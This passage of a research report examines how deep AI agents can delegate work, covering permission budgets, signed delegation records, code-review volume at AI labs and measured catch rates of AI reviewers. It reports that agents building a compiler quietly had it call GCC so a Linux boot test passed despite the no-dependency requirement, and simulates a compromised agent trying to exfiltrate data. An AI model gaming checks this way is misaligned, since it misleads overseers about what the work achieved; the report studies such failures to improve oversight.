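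Sub-agents in these systems may also misread their briefs. A new sub-agent normally can't see the earlier conversation and works from a message its parent writes. Most sub-agents also load the project's standing instructions, so anything the person puts there reaches them without being reworded at each layer.

Some of the extra layers exist to check work. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends having an independent sub-agent confirm that new code isn't merely fitted to its tests. The documentation's example of useful nesting is a reviewer that starts a separate verifier for each problem it finds. Anthropic also offers agent teams, in which one session leads and the others can message each other, so they can share findings without adding a layer.

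### Permission budgets and signed records

A coding tool's depth limit applies only inside that tool. When agents from different companies delegate to one another, the limit has to be passed along with the task. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a *delegation budget* with six ceilings: delegation depth, total potential damage, irreversible effects, sensitivity of the data, activity across different domains, and computing cost. Software outside the model tracks the budget. Agents can't change it, and no ceiling can rise when one agent hands work to another.

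Permissions shrink in the same way. An agent's scope consists of the resources *R*, action types *A* and classes of data *D* that it may use, along with a list *X* of actions that nobody may combine. If an agent with scope 1 delegates to one whose role has scope 2, the delegate receives

(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

The delegate can do only what both scopes allow, and it must obey the prohibitions in both. Muruaga proves that the resources a compromised agent could affect never increase from one handover to the next.

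The list of forbidden combinations covers a gap in ordinary permissions. An agent allowed to read confidential files and send email can leak the files without exceeding either permission. Muruaga's system keeps a record of the session and blocks the email if the agent has read the files.

The system gave the expected verdict in all 99 test chains, which had depths from two to eight. Muruaga also simulated a model under an attacker's control. Without the system, 75% to 100% of attempts to send data or money out succeeded, depending on the setting, and with it none did. The protection depends on a complete list of forbidden pairs, though. In another test, removing one pair let 39.9% of data thefts through. The system also lowered the share of legitimate tasks completed by 8.6 to 13.9 percentage points.

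Other proposals focus on proving that a chain of permissions is genuine. Each principal signs a record naming its delegate and what the delegate may do. Whoever receives a request then checks every signature and confirms that no agent passed on more authority than it had. In *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, Saavedra Martinez (2026) timed these checks in a prototype with 1,200 requests. Verification took 7 milliseconds on average without delegation and 51 with three levels, or roughly 14 more per level.

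A faster protocol, described in *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), checks a chain of five delegations in less than a millisecond. In a live test with two calls to a language model, it accounted for 2.35 milliseconds out of 2.7 seconds. Prakash nonetheless sets a default limit of three delegations and recommends no more than five. Speed can't be the reason for these limits, since even at 14 milliseconds per level, a chain of 100 levels would take only about 1.4 seconds.

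These records show who authorised what, but not whether the work is right. Muruaga likewise excludes the question of whether an authorised action is right.

Prakash's protocol lets an agent add a completion record with a fingerprint of its result and what the work cost. By default, the record is self-reported. The principal or an outside reviewer can countersign it, but somebody has to check the work first. Checking a country section takes 20 minutes, about 86,000 times as long as checking one more level of signatures.

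The records are more useful for limiting damage and tracing responsibility. After a failure, they identify the agents that passed the task on, which a principal needs to know when seeking redress down the chain. But they can leave gaps in spending limits. Prakash's budgets cap each permission separately, so an agent with a $5 limit could give ten delegates $5 each and every record would still pass. Other software has to track total spending.

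### Thirty thousand changes a day

Human review is easiest to measure in software companies, where programmers submit each change as a *pull request* and somebody approves it before it is *merged* into the shared code. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In the second quarter, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

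The number of changes then grew even faster. Anthropic merged about 2,500 a day in May and now merges more than 30,000 (Schmalbach, *Anthropic Merges 30,000 Changes a Day, and It Shows*, 2026). The higher figure dates to September (Rojas, *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring*, 2026). Git, the standard software for tracking versions of code, couldn't handle the volume, so Anthropic's engineers spent five months building a replacement.

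At ten minutes per change, reviewing 2,500 changes a day would take 52 people working eight hours each, and reviewing 30,000 would take 625.

Wang (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that once the Anthropic team's reviews were thorough and covered most changes, it began looking for the least human review time that would not increase reverts (changes undone after merging) or incidents (failures in the running system). According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026), changes go through automated checks, then AI reviewers, then approval by a person if the risk calls for it.

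InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the Claude Code team's code and that nobody on the team has a complete picture of it. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. This took little human time, but the rounds were worth far less than fifty independent reviews. If they had been repeated votes by one model on the same code, with the correlation of 0.80 that Chen measured, Kohli's formula would make them worth about 1.2 independent votes. They were probably worth more than that, since code usually changes between rounds. The team acknowledges that it still lacks one control it would like to have.

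Reverts and incidents are a sensible measure because they are real failures, but they include only the failures somebody has noticed. A security hole can go unexploited for years, and duplicated code causes no incident, though it makes every later change harder to review. If a company merges 12 times as many changes and wants no more incidents than before, the chance that a change causes one has to fall to a twelfth of what it was.

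*30 to 70 PRs a Day*, from the software company Honeycomb, reports that merges on the company's busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74, while AI came to write at least 82.6% of new code. Incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes, so the average change was about as safe as before. That is a good result for code written mostly by AI, but two and a half times as many changes would still mean about two and a half times as many incidents.

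Google DeepMind reported more human involvement in October 2026. According to Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of changes. This figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because someone may steer an agent without reviewing the finished code, or the reverse.

Some teams leave most of the review to agents. One merged 2,822 of 3,478 pull requests, or 81%, through a ten-stage agent review. That percentage doesn't measure what share of errors the review catches, which the team could estimate by planting errors or having people check a sample.

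AI products are also starting to approve code changes. Anthropic's Claude Ship reviews, fixes and approves pull requests under policies that a team sets, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Claude Ship* (2026). People who use it this way decide which kinds of change need their attention, and may never see the rest.

### Where reviewers ran short

A library or conference whose reputation depends on its reviewers is less free than a company to cut back on review. The Lean library Mathlib has about 2,600 open contributions. Lean can check their proofs automatically, but people have to judge whether the definitions are useful, and the usefulness of the definitions was the weak point of the proof that Ilin and Nugent's expert reviewed. If each contribution took an hour to review, the backlog would occupy one full-time reviewer for well over a year, although some may be drafts or waiting for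 their authors.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv, the preprint server where researchers post papers before formal review, limited each submitter to two papers a month and called this a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time. The cap restrains the most prolific submitters, but the total can grow as more people submit.

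STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to shift some of the checking to authors. Its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work.

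Requiring authors to be able to explain their papers may deter those who can't, and listing submissions publicly makes weak ones embarrassing, but neither rule establishes that a proof is correct. The previous two conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and by November the list for 2027 had 1,665. With the same number of reviewers, each paper would get about half as much of their time.

### Reviewing the evidence instead of every line

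These queues are a reason to change what people review. On this view, a reviewer should leave most of the code or proof unread and examine the evidence that it works: the tests, what they cover, and the statement a proof establishes.

The strain on reviewers' time supports this. Reading takes longer as agents write more, but a good set of tests can check any number of versions. At 5,000 lines a week, the pace assumed earlier for expert review of Lean code, reading Carlini's compiler would take 20 weeks. The reader still wouldn't know whether it could compile Linux, which a test can show directly. The argument is even stronger for the Fermat proof, because a reader who trusts the checker needs to read only the one-line theorem.

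Line-by-line reading is also less reliable than the effort it takes would suggest. METR's maintainers were inconsistent, and mistakes in the classification of finite simple groups went unnoticed for a long time.

But reviewing the evidence works only if it covers what the principal cares about, and the tests in METR's study often didn't. A subtler example is Carlini's compiler, which was supposed to work without depending on other software. On one common type of processor, Linux needs a piece of start-up code no larger than 32 kilobytes, and the agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes. The agents got around this by having their compiler call GCC for that piece. Linux starts, so a reviewer who checked only that would approve the compiler even though it still depends on other software.

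Carlini reports this openly, and also reports that the compiler's output runs more slowly than GCC's even with GCC's optimisations turned off. Carlini, who once tested companies' products for security flaws, is also uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified. Carlini writes that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

If one agent writes both the code and its tests, it can misread the request and write wrong code that still passes. Someone who reviews only the evidence therefore has to write the tests, or at least check them against the original request, and the tests for a large program may be long. A test of whether the compiler could work without GCC would have been short by comparison, since it only required removing GCC from the machine and checking whether Linux still compiled.

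## What depth do measured error and catch rates allow?

Most of the depths calculated so far are based on a reviewer catching 90% of faults. Studies from November 2026 measured catch rates from 8% to 100% for AI reviewers. Much of the difference seems to depend on how fully the requirements for the work are written down.

### Measured catch rates

AI reviewers do best on short programs with written requirements. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six models from six companies reviewed correct Python and Java programs and versions of them with a planted defect. The models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. When they also had to explain and fix any defect they found, they rejected 5.9% of the correct programs, and their fixes passed the tests for 93.1% of the buggy programs they rejected.

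These figures depend on a careful audit of the answer key. Under an earlier study's scoring, the models seemed to reject 20.3% of correct programs when asked for explanations and fixes. But many of those programs had real defects, and the code meant to verify one large set of them never ran its tests.

Models reviewing hardware designs have similar catch rates but raise many more false alarms. For *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 models a specification and one circuit design at a time, without letting them simulate it. Most of the faulty designs were real failures by AI code generators. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the 12 models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Some rejected a design for breaking requirements that the specification didn't contain.

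Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict also raised the accuracy of three weaker models by 11 to 16 percentage points. When the verdict came first, one model approved a design and then explained in the same reply why the design was wrong.

Changes to real software are much harder to judge. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, collected 90 AI-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but stricter tests and a check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, which could read the whole project and run its own tests, accepted 47% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% of the correct ones at its default effort setting. Across three Claude models and three effort settings, reviewers accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong changes.

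Some of those acceptances may have been right. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, an AI coder judged that the original request may not require what the failed test checks. The results also come from a single well-known project, and Opus often recalled the official fix. It accepted 71% of wrong changes in reviews that relied on this recall, compared with 46% in the others. This doesn't show that recall causes mistakes, because Opus may rely on it for the hardest changes.

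Catch rates are lower still when the reviewer gets no description of the problem. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. The best reviewer found about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful, so a team that judged it by its comments would overestimate how many bugs it catches. The other reviewers used older models, such as GPT-5.2, and newer models may do better.

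A small experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) supports the idea that a missing specification is part of the cause. AI reviewers checked code with planted bugs that broke a professional convention, such as how insurers divide a yearly premium into days. They caught anywhere from none to all of the bugs, depending on whether they could infer the convention from the code. Each test used five functions.

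There is less evidence on human reviewers. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written changes their projects had already accepted. The clinician in the study by Huang and colleagues seemed to catch only 9% of the AI's errors. When three expert developers labelled 60 review comments for Pereira and colleagues, their pairwise agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement.

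People also skip material that AI reviewers read. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One scientist said a human reviewer wouldn't have opened the raw code in which the AI found a possible flaw in a paper's core data. Another thought an AI's objection was correct but hadn't read enough of the code to be certain.

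### The depths these rates allow

The table applies these measurements to delegation trees in which every accepted piece must be correct. The allowed chance of any undetected error is either 5% or 0.1%, and errors are assumed to be independent. Work with tests and AI review has two rows because the measured rates differ so much.

| Kind of work | Escape rate | Pieces allowed at 5% | Depth at 5% with fan-out 1 / 5 / 20 | Pieces allowed at 0.1% | Human time at the 5% limit |
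|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof of a statement that a person has checked | Almost zero | No limit | No limit | No limit | Minutes to 56 hours, at any depth |
| Short programs with full requirements and AI review | 0.12% | 44 | 44 / 2 / 1 | 0 | 2.2 hours |
| Changes to real software with tests and AI review | 9.1% | 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 | No piece allowed |
| Expert judgement, if 10% of pieces are faulty and experts catch 90% of those | 1.1% | 4 | 4 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 1.5 hours |

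To get the second row, suppose agents submit 1,000 short programs and 100 are faulty, a rate that Farrag uses as an example. The reviewer accepts one of the faulty programs and about 867 of the 900 sound ones, so the escape rate is 1/868, or 0.12%. The chance that all accepted programs are sound is 95.05% for 44 programs and 94.94% for 45, so the limit is 44. With a fan-out of 5, a tree with two levels has 30 pieces and one with three has 155, so the depth is two. With a fan-out of 20, a tree with one level has 20 pieces and one with two has 420, so the depth is one. Getting 44 accepted programs produces about 6.7 rejections, which would take a person 2.2 hours at 20 minutes each.

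The catch rate in this row is probably too high, because Farrag's bugs were planted. On the same 42 hardware designs, Mahmud's reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones, so testing a checker with planted errors can overstate how many real errors it catches. If reviewers of short programs also miss three times as many real bugs as planted ones, the limit falls from 44 pieces to 14. That still allows one level with a fan-out of 5 but none with a fan-out of 20.

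In the third row, the stricter tests find that 16.7% of Django changes that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. Review by Opus cuts this by almost half, to 9.1%, but the risk from even one accepted change still exceeds the 5% limit. If none of the 32 disputed changes counts as wrong, and Opus misses the same share of the rest, the escape rate is about 4%, which allows only one piece.

Thirty accepted changes would contain 2.7 wrong ones on average, so a large job is very unlikely to be free of errors. Using agents for such work may still be acceptable if programmers can find and undo the wrong changes later. To allow 30 pieces under the 5% limit, the reviewer's catch rate would have to rise from 53% to about 99.2%.

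The fourth row assumes rates more favourable than the human figures above. No model's work on any task met the standard that Epoch applies to its employees, so the fault rate for AI work was 100% by that standard. At that rate, every piece a reviewer accepts is faulty, however good the reviewer is.

A formal proof avoids these limits, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the principal's claim. In OpenAI's release of mathematics papers, the code left out the main theorem in about 13% of cases, well above either tolerance. Reading the statement takes the same time however deep the tree is. The 0.1% limit also depends on both the reader and the proof checker being reliable enough. The 56 hours in the table is the earlier estimate for the definitions in the classification of finite simple groups.

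No other kind of work in the table meets the 0.1% limit even for one piece. A small test couldn't establish such reliability anyway. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none of Mahmud's 114 faulty designs, but by the 3/*n* rule this shows only that its miss rate is probably below 2.6%.

### Changing the inputs

A second reviewer helps much less if it tends to miss the same faults as the first. Suppose two reviewers of short programs each miss 1% of faults, and a piece passes only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, the limit rises from 44 pieces to almost 4,300, enough for five levels with a fan-out of 5. If their errors have the 0.39 correlation that Kohli measured between AI judges, the limit rises only to about 110, which still allows only two levels. For the Django changes, two reviewers with that correlation would still have an escape rate of about 6.6%.

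Repeating a review with the same model adds even less. When Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 changes a second time, it never changed its verdict. Mahmud took five answers per design from each of three models, and each model's five answers all agreed on 93% to 94% of the designs. Majority voting didn't improve accuracy.

Making checks ten times faster matters most when a person checks every piece. If a check takes two minutes instead of 20, the person can check 30 pieces in an hour instead of three. With a fan-out of 5, the person's time then allows two levels instead of none. But in the table's expert row, the error limit is still four pieces, so faster checks wouldn't make the tree any deeper.

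AI review is already cheap. Opus reviews at medium effort cost 9.5 cents on average, so reviewing all 155 pieces of the earlier tree would cost about $15. Spending more soon brings little benefit. Raising the effort from low to medium cost 41 cents for each extra wrong change caught, while raising it from medium to high cost $2.30 and caught only one more of the 55 wrong changes.

More reliable agents would help more. If 1.67% of Django changes were wrong after testing, instead of 16.7%, the same reviewer would allow six pieces, enough for one level of delegation with a fan-out of 5. This assumes the remaining faults would be no harder to spot.

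A single irreversible action can make an otherwise acceptable tree too risky. Suppose one of 30 short programs permanently deletes customer records, and the company accepts only a 0.1% chance that it deletes the wrong ones. The program's escape rate of 0.12% exceeds that limit, and the agent may also have received the wrong instructions, as happened with about 6% of the briefs in the records He analysed.

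A person can compare the planned deletion with the original request without relying on the agents in between. But if 6% of briefs are wrong and the person catches 90% of those, about 0.6% of approved deletions will still be wrong. Making a backup first is better, because the deletion is then reversible and no longer needs the stricter limit.

### When something other than checking sets the limit

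Checking is the main limit in the table's last two rows, but work on formal proofs shows that removing this limit isn't enough to make delegation succeed. Although a computer could check every proof, Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project. According to Martin, the Prove2Me platform solved this partly by letting agents ask which unproved pieces were ready to work on.

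Lean can reject a false proof, but it doesn't plan the work, so planning mistakes were still possible. According to Anthropic, on the fourth day of the successful run, one agent had estimated that a lemma would take days, but another noticed that the lemma's proof needed a theorem that the project expected to take months.

Similar problems arise when agents write software together. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* distinguishes a patch that fails its own tests from two patches that each pass alone but can't work together. In one setting of that 2026 study, agents usually agreed on which of them owned the contested code. Runs with an agreed owner passed 61% of the time, and the others 29%. But giving one agent all the contested work wouldn't work for a large team, because that agent would soon be overloaded.

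*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) shows that agents can fail to coordinate because they lack information. Without a signal about what other agents were changing, three models of different strengths failed every time. With the signal, the strongest models adapted every time and a small model adapted 60% of the time. A test of the combined program would have revealed the problem, but checking each agent's work separately would not.

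*An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) examined 1,440 failed checks on software that teams of agents had built from scratch. It identifies the main bottleneck as joining the parts and keeping agreements between agents. One broken part could make other agents' correct work fail. Most failures were incomplete features rather than crashes, and 86% of the failed items still earned partial credit.

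### How many failures come from weak verification?

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted failures in multi-agent systems into 14 types. About 44% of the failures they labelled came from system design, which includes unclear specifications, and 32% from agents working at cross purposes. Weak verification accounted for 23.5%.

Counting runs instead of individual failures makes verification look more important. Of the 1,642 runs in their data, He reports that 58.1% had a design failure, 53.3% had a failure between agents and 55.2% had a verification failure. About three-quarters of the runs had at least one failure, so those runs typically had failures in two of the three groups. Better checking would have caught some of the other failures, but someone would still have had to fix them.

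More recent evidence also points to several causes of failure. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the same classification to failed runs and found that the most common errors were ignoring another agent's input and checking work incorrectly. In *MAESTRO* (2026), about 75% of failures were silent, meaning the system returned a plausible but unusable answer with no error message, so only someone who inspected the output would notice.

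Finding a fault is also useless if nobody acts on it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists "detection without consequence" as a separate kind of failure. A measured catch rate therefore overstates the benefit of a reviewer whose objections other agents ignore.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most controlled comparison of single agents and teams. It tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, giving single agents and teams the same tools and the same total amount of text to work with. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a game that required a fixed sequence of steps, a team of agents that didn't communicate scored 70% lower than a single agent.

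The difference came largely from whether the task could be divided. In the financial task, separate agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. In the game, one agent could craft an object by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and pressing "craft". A team gave those steps to different agents and spent much of its budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues estimate that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked without checking one another and 4.4-fold when they had a coordinator. These figures are based on the text of the agents' logs and don't mean that final answers were wrong 17 times as often. Average success was 46.6% for single agents, 37.0% for independent teams and 46.3% for teams with a coordinator, so coordination made up for almost all of the loss but gave no average gain over a single agent. Error growth didn't significantly predict success once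 the analysis included other measures, such as efficiency.

Equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they put teams at a disadvantage if computing is cheap, because real teams can use more of it. Teams with a coordinator took 3.8 times as many turns as a single agent, and across all structures the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. The researchers extrapolate this to a hard limit of three or four agents for a fixed budget. Anthropic's 1,000-agent Fermat team shows that the limit doesn't apply to every kind of work. Those agents had much more computing power and could claim tasks from a database without discussing them with everyone.

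Compute can still limit the number of agents, as it did when a hundred of them shared one machine, but at 9.5 cents a review it is less likely to limit the depth of checking. Information lost between levels is a stronger limit. In He's model, a two-tier team of agents outperforms a single agent at equal cost only when a task involves more than about 400 findings. Most jobs are smaller, so an extra tier would make the result worse even if checking were free.

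Unclear specifications limit depth in a different way, because they make it uncertain what counts as a fault. The dispute over 32 of the 55 wrong Django changes affects the results more than the choice between medium and high effort does. Even a better reviewer can't settle what the requester meant unless someone asks, and in a deep tree several agents may stand between the two.

Liability affects depth mainly by determining how much risk is acceptable. Lowering the tolerance from 5% to 0.1% reduces the limit for short programs from 44 pieces to none. If a mistake costs only money, insurance or a supplier's deposit may let the principal accept the higher risk. Neither makes the work more accurate, so a principal who can't accept the harm still needs a better check or a way to undo the mistake.
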